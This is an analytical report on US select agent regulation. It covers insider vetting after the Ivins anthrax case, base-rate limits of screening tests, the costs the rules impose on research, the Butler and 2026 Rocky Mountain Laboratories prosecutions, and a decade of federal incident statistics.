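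Other people knew more about Ivins than the Army did. A counselor who treated him in 2000 later told reporters that he had described a plan to poison a young woman. The counselor alerted her clinic and the local police, who told her they could do nothing without knowing who the woman was. Also in 2000, Ivins wrote to a former colleague about his paranoia and joked about the headline it might produce, given his work with anthrax. Years later, he told investigators that he had broken into sorority houses as a younger man.

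The FBI's current check would almost certainly have cleared Ivins. He had no criminal conviction because nobody had prosecuted him for the burglaries. He had sought treatment voluntarily, and the mental health ban was written not to cover voluntary treatment.

A suitability assessment would have had a better chance, but only if his managers asked the right questions and acted on the answers. The rules do not require employers to read medical files. The duty to report colleagues applies only to an institution's own staff, so it would not have covered a counselor in private practice or a friend who had moved to another job.

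Another Tier 1 rule deals more directly with the late nights alone in the laboratory that made investigators suspicious of Ivins. The responsible official must now approve anyone who wants to enter the laboratory outside normal hours. A senior anthrax researcher would probably have received approval, but somebody might have asked why Ivins suddenly needed so many late nights.

The Army's biological surety program seems the best fit because it includes a review of medical files. The Army introduced it within a few years of the attacks, yet Ivins still had access to Army laboratories in 2007. His case is an imperfect test, because any crime he had committed was already in the past, but it suggests that stricter rules are of little use if officials do not follow up on what they find.

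The panel also reached its conclusion in hindsight, reading one man's file after the government had named him as a murderer. Its chairman had long consulted for the FBI. Many people have psychiatric histories, and very few of them attack anyone. But a stated plan to poison someone is far more specific than a diagnosis, and an employer who learned of it could justify suspending access without a psychological theory.

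### Why two expert bodies opposed a national program

After Ivins's death, the government considered requiring a program like the Army's at every laboratory with select agents. The NSABB advised against it in May 2009. In a report later that year, the National Research Council favored keeping the FBI's check, widening appeals and strengthening trust and responsibility within laboratories.

The NSABB argued that rules designed around weapons are a poor match for germs. Most select agents exist in nature, so even a perfectly trustworthy workforce would not stop someone from getting them elsewhere. They also multiply, so a theft is hard to notice. The older reliability programs covered secret government projects, whose staff expected close scrutiny, whereas almost all research on select agents is unclassified and much of it takes place at universities.

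The board also had a more basic objection, which was that it found very little evidence that the extra tests could identify the people who pose a threat. It expected the tests to drive talented scientists into other fields or countries, and it worried that cutting off select agent researchers from their peers could increase the danger. Several of the people it consulted thought the best defense was laboratory leaders who paid attention to their staff.

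The board took the very low rate of FBI refusals as evidence that institutions were already screening people extremely well. The National Research Council pointed out that the low rate could also mean the FBI's criteria were too loose. Nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied, so nobody could tell from the refusal rate which explanation was right.

The council's committee was also cautious about adding tests. A screening process that applicants find intrusive or unfair may leave some of them resentful, including people who pass and go on to work with dangerous germs. The committee acknowledged there was no clear evidence that such resentment affects later behavior. It also warned that managers who trust a test may relax their other precautions.

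There is a good reply to both bodies. Weak evidence for psychological tests is a reason not to rely on them, but it has little bearing on simpler steps, such as reading a file the employer already has or calling a doctor the employee has named. Those steps would have mattered most in Ivins's case. The small number of past attacks is also less reassuring than it seems, because a single insider with the right germ could do enormous harm. But a rule that punishes people for disclosing treatment could lead them to avoid treatment or lie about it, and managers would then know less than before.

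The 2012 rule divided the select agent list by risk, as the NSABB had suggested, but did not impose the Army's program on civilian laboratories. This compromise seems reasonable because it concentrates the most intrusive vetting on the people who could do the most damage.

### The problem of false alarms

Both bodies worried about tests partly because attackers are so rare that even an accurate test would flag mostly innocent people.

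The National Research Council borrowed a hypothetical example from an earlier study of polygraphs. In it, ten of 10,000 government employees are spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. Examiners could reduce the false alarms to about 40 by making the test less sensitive, but eight spies would then pass.

The same calculation applies to select agents. Suppose that one of the 8,902 people with active assessments is planning an attack, and that a test flags 90 percent of attackers and 5 percent of everyone else. These rates are illustrative, and a real test would probably be less accurate. The test would wrongly flag about 445 of the other 8,901 people, so a flagged person would have about a one in 500 chance of being the attacker.

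The test still has value. It raises the probability for a flagged person eighteenfold, from one in 8,902, and reduces the number of people who need a closer look by about 95 percent, but a flag would be a very poor reason to fire someone.

If the government gave the same test to all of the about 260 million adults in the United States, again with one attacker among them, the test would wrongly flag about 13 million people. The chance that any given person it flagged was the attacker would be about one in 14 million.

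Follow-up checks help, but they help the smaller group much more. In the table, everyone who fails one test is assumed to take another that is equally accurate and completely independent.

| Tests failed | Innocent people still flagged, of 8,902 with access | Chance that a flagged person is the attacker | Innocent people still flagged, of 260 million adults | Chance that a flagged person is the attacker |
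|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 445 | 0.2% | 13 million | 1 in 14 million |
| Two | 22 | 3.5% | 650,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Three | 1 | 40% | 32,500 | 1 in 45,000 |

Each extra test also gives the attacker another chance to pass, so the probability of catching them falls from 90 percent with one test to 73 percent with three. Real tests would do worse than the table suggests because they are not independent. Two questionnaires about stress, for example, would tend to flag the same anxious but harmless people.

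The groups differ in how many people take the test and how rare attackers are. If attackers were as common among all adults as in the assumed laboratory group, there would be about 29,000 of them, and a flagged person would again have a 0.2 percent chance of being one. There would still be about 13 million false alarms. A government can therefore reduce false alarms by vetting fewer people, even without a better test. The same arithmetic would apply to checks on the users of an AI system.

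The FBI investigated more than 400 people in depth during the anthrax case, which lasted over eight years. That is close to the 445 false alarms in the smaller group. Investigating thirteen million false alarms as thoroughly would take about 29,000 times as much work.

These calculations apply to tests for general warning signs, such as debt, depression or an odd answer on a questionnaire. They are a weaker argument against acting on specific evidence. Very few innocent scientists tell a counselor that they have planned a poisoning, so a report like that would raise suspicion by much more than a factor of 18.

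### The charges at Rocky Mountain Laboratories

Employers also have to decide what to do when someone who has already passed the checks comes under investigation. A 2026 case of this kind involves Rocky Mountain Laboratories, a National Institutes of Health site in Hamilton, Montana, that has a level 4 laboratory.

On January 25, 2026, customs officers at Detroit's airport questioned two National Institutes of Health researchers, Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe, who were returning from the Republic of Congo during an mpox outbreak there. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan (*Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*), the men told officers that a large black case held diagnostic and testing equipment, but it contained 113 vials. On June 2, prosecutors charged both men with conspiring to smuggle the virus and making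 false statements. They face up to five years in prison.

These are allegations, and the law presumes both men innocent. The word "smuggling" sounds more alarming than the test results reported by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan. Of the 20 vials the FBI had tested by then, 17 contained deactivated mpox virus, one contained chickenpox virus and two contained only human DNA. The government has not accused either man of planning to hurt anyone.

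In *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* (Houghton and Allen, 2026), a dozen scientists said that any errors seemed to concern paperwork and posed no threat to the public. Some saw the arrests as part of a wider government campaign against virus researchers. The laboratory results so far support their view that the public was not in danger, though they may be inclined to defend a colleague. The charge of lying is more serious for vetting. Laboratories depend on staff to report their own mistakes and account for what they carry, so a proven lie to federal officers would matter even if every vial was harmless.

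A whistleblower made separate allegations about what the laboratory did next. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana described them in a letter to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which appears in his office's *Sheehy Calls for HHS Investigation into Alleged Misconduct by Rocky Mountain Laboratories* (2026). The whistleblower alleged that Munster and his associates moved freely around the site, including the level 4 building, on January 26, and that managers restricted their access on January 27. One associate allegedly regained full access later. No court or inspector has confirmed this account.

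Sheehy also raised two possible exposures of staff to Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever virus, one after a bite through protective equipment and one involving a hole in such equipment. These are biosafety incidents, and better background checks would not have prevented them. The letter calls for particularly thorough vetting of scientists with foreign connections. Munster is Dutch and Kwe is Cameroonian, and neither nationality disqualifies a person under the FBI's criteria.

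Being stopped at an airport would not make someone a restricted person either. An indictment for a crime with a possible five-year sentence would, but prosecutors began this case with a criminal complaint instead. So from January until at least June, the decision about access probably rested mainly with the employer. Sheehy's letter mentions that Munster has worked with Ebola virus, a Tier 1 agent, and the rules on continuing suitability assessments exist for such decisions.

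The inspector general's office has since opened a review of how the National Institutes of Health vets laboratory employees with access to high-risk pathogens, according to Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026). HHS OIG's *Recent Activity* lists the project, "Rocky Mountain Laboratory Employee Vetting," as announced on October 15, 2026. The announcement mentions concerns from members of Congress but does not say that Sheehy's letter prompted the review, and it is unclear whether investigators will examine the events of January. The inspector general's office also took part in the criminal investigation.

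The review has not yet produced findings. If the whistleblower is right about the dates, managers took two days to restrict access. Whether that was too slow depends on when they learned about the airport stop and what federal agents told them.

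## What the rules cost research

A laboratory that handles select agents spends money and time on alarms, inventories and background checks that it could otherwise spend on experiments. The size of that burden matters for any later scheme that would slow down mostly innocent people, including checks on users of AI tools. Most estimates of it trace back to a single 2010 study.

### Fewer papers per dollar

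Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied whether the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Act had harmed research on anthrax and Ebola virus. They compared how many papers were published, and who wrote them together, before and after 2002. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, they took funding figures from two databases of research grants and excluded papers that the laws would not affect, such as review articles. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but is not a select agent.

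By most measures, research on anthrax and Ebola grew. Papers per year, the number of authors and the arrival of new authors all indicated a more active field, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010). More organizations took part, and they collaborated more. The work did not retreat into a few "gatekeeper" institutions, although some scientists had expected it to. There was no mass exodus of American scientists, and the Army became much more collaborative, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010).

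Dias and her colleagues found two bad signs. Authors left anthrax and Ebola research at a higher rate after 2002, while *Klebsiella* researchers did not. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. The number of papers per million dollars of US funding also fell sharply. The table also gives these figures as dollars per paper.

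| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and her colleagues concluded that select agent research had become roughly two to five times as expensive. That range does not account for the rising cost of *Klebsiella* papers. If anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have become more expensive at the same rate, the unexplained increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

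### Did the rules cause the drop?

The *Klebsiella* figures help rule out causes that affected all of microbiology. For example, Morse points out that universities were making researchers pay more of their salaries out of grants. That would have raised the cost of *Klebsiella* papers too, so it cannot explain why anthrax research did so much worse.

The comparison cannot rule out other changes that affected only anthrax and Ebola, and one such change was a very large increase in funding. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had $270 million for bioterrorism research in fiscal year 2002 and at least $1.5 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. The number of anthrax papers rose while papers per dollar fell by more than 80 percent, so anthrax funding must have grown more than fivefold.

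A funding surge like that would reduce papers per dollar for a while even without new rules. Suppose a laboratory publishes 17 papers a year on a budget of $1 million. If its budget jumps to $6 million and the extra money goes to a new building and to staff who have yet to publish, it still produces 17 papers. That is just under three per million dollars, the same drop that Dias and her colleagues found for anthrax.

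Papers per dollar is also a crude measure of what research achieves. A vaccine trial in monkeys inside a high-containment laboratory costs far more than a study of bacterial genes, and each might lead to one paper. Morse notes that the study did not account for the kind of research or the cost of animal experiments. If biodefense money moved anthrax research toward vaccines and drugs, efficiency by this measure would fall even if the vaccines worked.

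The same laws covered anthrax and Ebola, but the cost per paper rose much more for anthrax. Ebola laboratories already worked at the highest containment level, so the rules may have added less to their existing practices. Anthrax may also have received more of the new money after the letters. Dias and her colleagues acknowledged that they could not match funding to particular papers, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

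Morse worked at CDC, which enforces the rules, and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version in 1996, so he had a reason to doubt the study, but his objections are sound. The rules probably did make research more expensive, but the fivefold figure for anthrax also reflects a funding boom and possibly a change in the type of research. Researchers' own accounts suggest a smaller effect. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork.

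### Money and staff time

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) describes the costs case by case. The team talked to researchers, safety officers, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories, mainly about the 2012 and 2017 changes to the rules. They focused on opportunity costs, meaning the experiments, training and careers that institutions gave up to comply. Their cases show what can happen, but they spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to measure how common each problem was.

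Keeping a security system running costs about as much as buying and installing it. These costs are hardest on public health and veterinary laboratories, which mostly pay for their own buildings. The average veterinary diagnostic laboratory is about 40 years old and would need major work to meet the standards. Drug companies often hire contract laboratories instead of securing their own, but the contract laboratories include the cost of security in their fees. The government pays for most of that research, so unless Congress raises the biodefense budget, the government can fund fewer experiments as security costs rise.

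Background checks and suitability assessments for work with Tier 1 agents can cost more than $2,000 per person. At that rate, a university would spend about $30,000 to assess a team of 15 working on anthrax, a small sum compared with the price of the laboratory. Institutions usually pay for these assessments from their own funds rather than from scientists' grants.

A 2017 rule cost far more. Two years earlier, the government had discovered that Defense Department laboratories had sent out anthrax samples that might still have been alive. The rule required every laboratory to prove that its own methods of killing select agents worked. This cost from about $100,000, for two agents that need only moderate containment, to several million dollars, for a laboratory with several agents and methods. Because the proof required experiments, the money came from research budgets. Nearly a year later,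 several virus laboratories still had no approved method. Institutions complained that the Federal Select Agent Program had not made clear what proof it would accept, and some local safety committees responded by setting extremely strict standards of their own.

One scientist told Berger and colleagues that administration took up as much as 20 to 25 percent of his time. This was partly because inspectors sometimes interpreted the same rule differently from one year to the next, so laboratories had to rewrite their documents.

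Laboratories may have kept some of these records unnecessarily. Casman told Grant in 2010 that researchers had to record precise volumes even when they moved a few drops from one container to another. But according to the National Academies' *Research with Select Agents and Toxins* (2016), a White House committee reported in 2015 that the rules required laboratories to record exact quantities only for toxins. The committee wanted FSAP to ensure that nobody asked laboratories to measure bacteria and viruses this way.

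### Delay

The FBI's records check takes from one month to a few months for US citizens and can take much longer for foreigners. Until it is complete, a new employee can enter the laboratory only with an escort and can do little or no work with select agents. Some laboratories have stopped hiring foreigners because they cannot afford to pay someone who is waiting for clearance. The wait also uses up grant time, because grants end on a fixed date.

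The waits were longer in the Army, which adds medical and psychological tests. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at USAMRIID, told Grant that it took her about a month to get into a level 4 laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a level 3 laboratory and start training. This comparison overstates the effect of the civilian rules, because much of the extra time was due to the Army's own requirements.

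Delays hurt researchers most at the start of their careers. Berger and colleagues heard that a graduate degree involving select agents takes one to two years longer than average. A junior professor, who has only a few years to win grants and publish before a tenure decision, may spend much of that time setting up a compliant laboratory.

### Lost samples and foreign partners

When the rules came into force, some scientists destroyed their collections instead of registering them. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale documented many such cases, and the National Academies chapter that cites their work concludes that irreplaceable samples were lost. Hospital laboratories also routinely destroy new samples of select agents because they lack the resources to transfer them legally. Germs change over time, so researchers with only old samples may miss changes in how a germ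 causes disease or how well a vaccine works against it.

One example is research on valley fever, a fungal infection. The microbiologist John Galgiani had relied on laboratories to send him samples from sick patients. Under the new rules, those laboratories started destroying the samples instead, and his research stopped, according to The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*. The fungus was no longer on the select agent list by 2015.

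Morse replies that FSAP worked hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and that some might have disappeared anyway because nobody was paying to maintain them. Without a count of what existed beforehand, we can't tell how much was lost because of the rules. But a lack of funding doesn't easily explain Galgiani's case, since the samples were fresh and he wanted them.

The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. Dias and her colleagues found that after 2002 American scientists wrote more papers with foreign partners on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent anthrax. The rules affected that kind of anthrax research least, so either scientists became more cautious than the rules required or something else caused the decline.

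Counts of joint papers don't measure how hard the collaboration was. Hensley had been trying for nine months to get a virus sample from Germany. It had been taken from an American soldier who died of Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever. She thought laws in other countries, similar to the American ones, had made foreign partners hesitant to share. Several institutions told Berger and colleagues that they had ended or sharply cut programs for visiting scientists, because visitors usually had to go through the host's vetting even if they had passed the same checks at home.

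### Researchers who switched to other germs

When CDC first proposed listing the SARS virus, commenters warned that the burden would drive experts away. Berger and colleagues report that it did. After the government listed the virus in 2012, many SARS researchers closed their programs and moved to germs outside the list. One of them already knew the requirements from earlier work with select agents. A related virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic several years later, which makes the loss look more serious, although it is hard to know how much a few more SARS laboratories would have helped.

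Other researchers stay in the field but run some experiments on a weakened or related germ that isn't on the list. The results may not apply to the dangerous germ.

Whole institutions also gave up their registration, 105 of them between 2015 and 2024, including 43 in the first two years. The reasons they gave included a change of research focus, a transfer of the work elsewhere and a wish to reduce paperwork. Some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents altogether, partly because they feared penalties for mistakes in the required reports. This could delay the discovery of an outbreak.

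Several universities told Berger and colleagues that they had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years but had kept hiring people who study tuberculosis. The tuberculosis bacterium is not a select agent, but research on it also needs a level 3 laboratory. In one respect this is a better comparison than *Klebsiella*, because the buildings and precautions are similar to those for select agents. The hiring pattern suggests that the select agent rules, or the funding for select agents, discouraged universities, rather than the general difficulty of high-containment work.

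The National Academies committee argued that the rules might impede research that could protect people from these germs. It also objected that strict controls on every listed agent hampered legitimate work on the less dangerous ones. Part of this criticism was out of date by 2016, because the government had created Tier 1 four years earlier and reserved the strictest rules for it. The committee also relied on the cost estimate by Dias and her colleagues, so its report is not independent evidence that costs rose fivefold.

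### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Scientists' fear of prosecution grew after the case of Thomas Butler, a leading plague researcher at Texas Tech University. On January 14, 2003, Butler reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory, and FBI agents rushed to Lubbock. He later signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed them, according to CBS News' *'Plague Prof.' Convicted Of Lesser*. He has since said that he signed it under duress.

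Prosecutors first charged Butler with smuggling plague samples into the country, transporting them improperly and lying about them. Months later they added charges of theft, embezzlement and fraud, bringing the total to 69. Most of the new charges concerned payments from two drug companies for research unrelated to plague. The government accused Butler of defrauding the university. One of his lawyers described the matter as a contract dispute, according to The Scientist's *Thomas Butler convicted*.

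In December 2003 a jury acquitted Butler on 22 counts, including smuggling and lying to the FBI, and convicted him on 47. Only three of the convictions involved plague, all for a shipment to a researcher in Tanzania, according to OODA Loop. The judge could have imposed nine years but chose two (Malakoff 2004, *Butler Gambles on Appeal*). Butler also had to pay more than $50,000 in fines and restitution, and he gave up his medical license and his job. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in May 2006.

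Prominent scientists protested before the trial had ended. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the Attorney General, and four Nobel laureates issued a statement. *In Support of Thomas C. Butler*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called the prosecution "grossly disproportionate" to the alleged offenses. But Miller's *Butler verdict perplexes* reported that at least a few researchers thought the convictions proved Butler partly guilty, and that several others refused to comment.

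The case is weak evidence about the select agent rules. Butler reported the missing vials about three weeks before the Bioterrorism Act's registration rules took effect, and most of his convictions were about money. But his colleagues could see that the investigation had started with his own report. A scientist who later found a gap in an inventory might well have decided it was safer to say nothing, and such silence would undermine a system that relies on laboratories to report their losses.

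The evidence that scientists changed their behavior is mostly anecdotal. Lehman, a geologist at Texas Tech, sent colleagues an angry essay about the case (Lehman 2004) and invited them to forward it to anyone "not afraid to receive this." Many select agent researchers in a later survey, cited by Morse, worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Several veterinary laboratories told Berger and colleagues that the risk of penalties for administrative mistakes was one reason they gave up registration. However, new authors continued to enter anthrax and Ebola research after 2002.

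### The case for paying the price

In the same survey, 93.4 percent of investigators still said the government should regulate select agents, and they rated the FBI's records check the most effective part of the system. Hensley described the rules to Grant as "the price of doing business," even though they slowed her work. The survey would have missed anyone who had already left the field because of the rules, so support among everyone affected may be lower.

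According to The Scientist's *Feared Rules Save Research Time*, Charles Schable, who ran a bioterrorism program at CDC, accepted that scientists who handle the most dangerous organisms are already careful and do not need the rules. But the government cannot tell in advance which applicants are careful and honest. Checking everyone will waste nearly every applicant's time, but that does not mean the screening has failed.

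Defenders can also argue that some of the losses researchers count are benefits. When laboratories give up their anthrax and scientists move to other germs, there are fewer places to steal it from and fewer insiders who could misuse it. *Trimming tiers* describes the drop in research as something the government at least expected and possibly wanted. This argument is strongest for a laboratory that held a dangerous germ and rarely used it, and much weaker for a hospital that destroys a patient's sample or a veterinary laboratory that stops looking for a disease.

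### Getting agents off the list

Removing less dangerous agents from the list could reduce the burden on research without weakening the controls on anthrax. The government has added agents more readily than removed them. The list grew from just over 40 entries in 1997 to 79 by 2008. A federal advisory committee later recommended dropping 19 agents, according to CIDRAP, and the 2012 rule removed or excluded 13. Since then the government has added two agents to Tier 1 and removed none.

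*Trimming tiers*, by three researchers at Georgetown University, says the problem is that there are no public criteria for removing a germ from the list. It compares the list with the one for endangered species, where the Fish and Wildlife Service uses the same published criteria to add and remove species, so everyone knows what counts as recovery. Listing a species also encourages people to protect it, whereas listing a germ discourages people from studying it, even when research could make it less dangerous.

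One proposal would set thresholds for evidence such as how deadly a disease is without treatment and whether effective vaccines and drugs are available. The government would have to reconsider the status of any agent that met them, though the agent would not come off the list automatically. Funding agencies could also use the thresholds to decide which experiments to pay for first. Plague is one of the proposal's examples of an agent whose old reputation as a weapon may be given too much weight, considering modern sanitation and medicine.

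To see what sets Tier 1 apart, the authors reviewed the published evidence on every listed agent.

| | Tier 1 agents | Other select agents |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine has passed mid-stage trials or has a license abroad | 73% | 38% |
| A vaccine is available in quantity, or soon could be | 40% | 15% |
| A treatment exists | 73% | 13% |
| Average death rate without treatment | 48% | 24% |
| The disease spreads between hosts | 53% | 56% |

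These results complicate the paper's argument. The agents with the strictest rules have the most vaccines and drugs, but they should have the fewest if strict rules prevented development. They probably have the most because governments feared these agents for decades and paid for countermeasures, which suggests that enough money can overcome the burden of the rules. Tier 1 has only 15 entries, so the percentages are rough.

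Thresholds would also need careful design. A vaccine that has passed a trial protects nobody until someone makes and distributes it, so the paper counts development and availability separately. A drug that works in a hospital may be of little use if thousands of people fall ill before doctors recognize the disease. But published thresholds would at least let outsiders see why an agent remained on the list, and the paper credits the government with explaining its criteria more clearly in its latest review.

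That review ended with the five removals of January 2025. The departments had proposed dropping two of the three *Brucella* species and the maize mildew nine years earlier, in January 2016. They had also proposed dropping the weakened Pasteur strain of anthrax and the bacteria that cause Q fever and typhus, but all three were still on the list in March 2025.

Taking *Brucella* off the list most helps laboratories that work only with *Brucella*, because they no longer need registration, federal inspections or FBI checks. A laboratory that also holds anthrax still needs all three. The change also lets researchers repeat the 2010 comparison in reverse. If funding stays steady and the cost per paper falls for *Brucella* but not for listed germs, that would be better evidence of the rules' effect on research than the anthrax figures, because there would be no surge in funding to confuse the result.

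## What the record shows about preventing misuse

Whether the rules are worth their cost depends on how much misuse they prevent. It has been 25 years since the anthrax letters, and there has been no known fatal germ attack in the United States since then. Supporters of the rules can draw three different claims from this:

- No known mass-casualty attack since 2001 has used an agent from a registered US laboratory.
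- The rules have made theft and careless handling rarer.
- The rules are the reason there has been no such attack.

Someone could accept that there has been no attack and still doubt that the rules had anything to do with it.

### Attacks since 2001

There appears to have been no such attack, and the official figures contain no sign of the thefts that might come before one. Reports to Congress that CDC (2017) released under a freedom of information request cover February 2003 through the end of 2015 and list no confirmed thefts. The Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft from 2016 through 2024. It also knows of no illness or death among the general public since 2003 that resulted from work in a regulated laboratory.

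The absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a theft is reported only if someone notices it. If the Justice Department was right about Bruce Ivins, an insider took spores from the flask RMR-1029 without the loss appearing in any inventory, and the authorities learned of it from the letters.

An attack is harder to miss, but a small one that resembled a natural outbreak could still escape notice today. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella and made 751 people ill. It took about a year to establish that they had done it on purpose.

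Attackers have also used ricin, a toxin on the select agent list. In April 2013 James Everett Dutschke of Mississippi mailed it to President Obama, a senator and a local judge. The next month Shannon Richardson, an actress in Texas, mailed it to Obama and Mayor Michael Bloomberg of New York, and tried to frame her husband. In September 2020 Pascale Ferrier sent ricin from Canada to President Trump and to law enforcement officials in Texas. All three pleaded guilty, and their letters killed nobody.

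None of the three took ricin from a registered laboratory. They didn't need to, because it comes from the seeds of a common garden plant. Ricin also turned up in the mail in South Carolina in 2003 and in a Senate office in 2004. Those cases are unsolved, so a laboratory source is possible, but no public evidence points to one.

The rules probably never affected attackers like Dutschke, Richardson and Ferrier. There is no sign that any of them wanted something from a laboratory, so there is little reason to treat the ricin letters as displacement, meaning that the rules closed one route and attackers moved to an easier one. Members of a Minnesota militia group had made ricin in the early 1990s, before the government regulated select agents at all. If the rules did push somebody from anthrax to ricin, that would count in the rules' favor, because ricin poisoning does not spread from person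 to person.

### Ten years of figures

The Federal Select Agent Program published little about its own performance until June 2016, when it issued its first annual report. The report was part of the response to an internal CDC review and to advice from a White House committee, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). The program has now issued ten annual reports.

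| Year | Registered institutions | Thefts | Losses | Exposures (to 2019) or releases (from 2020) | New suspensions | Matters sent to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 0 | 12 | 199 | 3 | 16 |
| 2016 | 276 | 0 | 8 | 177 | 3 | 12 |
| 2017 | 263 | 0 | 9 | 199 | 2 | 18 |
| 2018 | 253 | 0 | 8 | 185 | 5 | 9 |
| 2019 | 247 | 0 | 13 | 195 | 1 | 18 |
| 2020 | 244 | 0 | 13 | 158 | 0 | 18 |
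| 2021 | 233 | 0 | 8 | 177 | 2 | 22 |
| 2022 | 234 | 0 | 6 | 170 | 0 | 24 |
| 2023 | 226 | 0 | 8 | 215 | 0, plus 1 revocation | 16 |
| 2024 | 230 | 0 | 9 | 273 | 0 | 14 |

A loss means a laboratory cannot account for material. There were 94 losses in ten years, and the usual explanation is bad paperwork or a sample destroyed by mistake. Of the nine in 2024, the laboratory recovered one, and the Federal Select Agent Program traced the other eight to record keeping. For 2020, USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) attributes nine of the 13 losses to mistaken destruction and four to accounting errors. The FBI found no link to a crime in any of them.

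Between 2003 and 2006, three laboratories could not find mice they had infected. Investigators believed that other mice had eaten them or that staff had thrown them out with the bedding. In another older case, the FBI tracked a missing shipment to Belgium, where it had ended up in an incinerator.

The reports to Congress list only three confirmed losses from 2003 to 2013. One was a package that a courier apparently damaged and threw away in 2007. According to Morse, it was the only confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers between 2004 and 2010. The other two came in 2013, when a patient sample never reached its destination and a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever, went missing. The FBI found no criminal intent behind the vial's disappearance, but the vial was not found. From 2014 the government counted every failure to account for an agent as a loss, so the higher numbers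 since then do not mean that laboratories became more careless.

Losses also make up much of the table's column for matters sent to the FBI. The 14 matters in 2024 were the nine losses, two discoveries of agents that were in the wrong place or missing from the inventory, a trespasser who did not enter a registered room, a former employee connected with a loss, and a suspicious email. In 2022 the FBI considered none of the 24 matters for criminal investigation. In 2023 it considered seven of 16, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Those seven are the entries in the table most relevant to misuse, but the program's summary for that year does not give the outcome.

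A release is an exposure of a worker or an escape from the innermost layer of containment. Release counts mainly measure safety. The figures before and after 2020 are not directly comparable, because the early summaries counted only exposures. In 2019, for example, there were 195 exposures but 219 releases. The larger number comes from a report to Congress obtained by Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group.

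The 273 releases in 2024 were a record for the decade, but none made anyone ill. Most of the increase since 2020 came from unregistered laboratories, typically after they handled a patient's sample before they knew what was in it. Their reports rose from 89 to 190, while reports from registered laboratories rose from 69 to 83.

**Suspensions.** About ten laboratory registrations had been suspended or revoked by 2016, according to a 2017 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report cited by Anderson-Samways and Acharya. They argue that laboratories would behave dangerously more often if nobody could take away their registration. The annual reports add ten suspensions from 2017 to 2021 and one revocation in 2023. All five suspensions in 2018 were partial, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

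There were 13 new suspensions from 2015 to 2018 and only three in the next six years. Laboratories may have followed the rules better, or the government may have become more lenient. Inspectors also saw less in person during the pandemic. In 2021 they did only 19 of 206 inspections entirely on site, 106 entirely remotely, and the rest as a mix of the two, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

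### Did theft and carelessness become rarer?

For theft, nobody can tell whether the zeros since 2003 are an improvement, because there was no national count of missing agents before then.

Canada's experience suggests that thefts are rare in well-regulated systems. Its authorities received one report of a stolen agent between 2018 and 2022, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*. The institution filed the report after a student threatened to steal something, but no theft had taken place.

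There is better evidence on carelessness, and it is mildly encouraging. The reports to Congress describe 13 incidents from 2003 to 2014 that made 16 workers ill. In the next ten years there were two incidents, in 2020 and 2023, with one ill worker each, and the 2020 incident happened at an unregistered institution. The drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It may reflect better habits, but the numbers of registered institutions and shipments were also falling, and both changes would reduce accidents even if nobody became more careful.

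The total number of reports, by contrast, rose. CDC's records show 83 reports of thefts, losses and releases in the almost four years to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year, and 243 in 2009 alone. Accidents are unlikely to have become more than ten times as common so quickly. Laboratories had probably become more willing to report them, and one reason may have been what happened to a university that failed to do so.

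### Failures that inspectors did not find

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, from a select agent. Two months later tests indicated that three other workers had been exposed to the bacteria that cause Q fever. The university did not report either incident, although it was required to report both immediately.

The violations at Texas A&M came to light in 2007 because Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, requested the university's records under Texas law. CDC then suspended all of the university's work with select agents. When inspectors looked closely, they found further violations, including work with select agents by people who lacked approval. The university paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

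An inspector can check locks, training records and inventories in a few days, but cannot easily discover an infection that the university has decided not to record. The fine showed other laboratories that hiding an infection could leave them worse off than reporting it. Some scientists had drawn the opposite lesson from the prosecution of Thomas Butler, who had reported his own missing vials.

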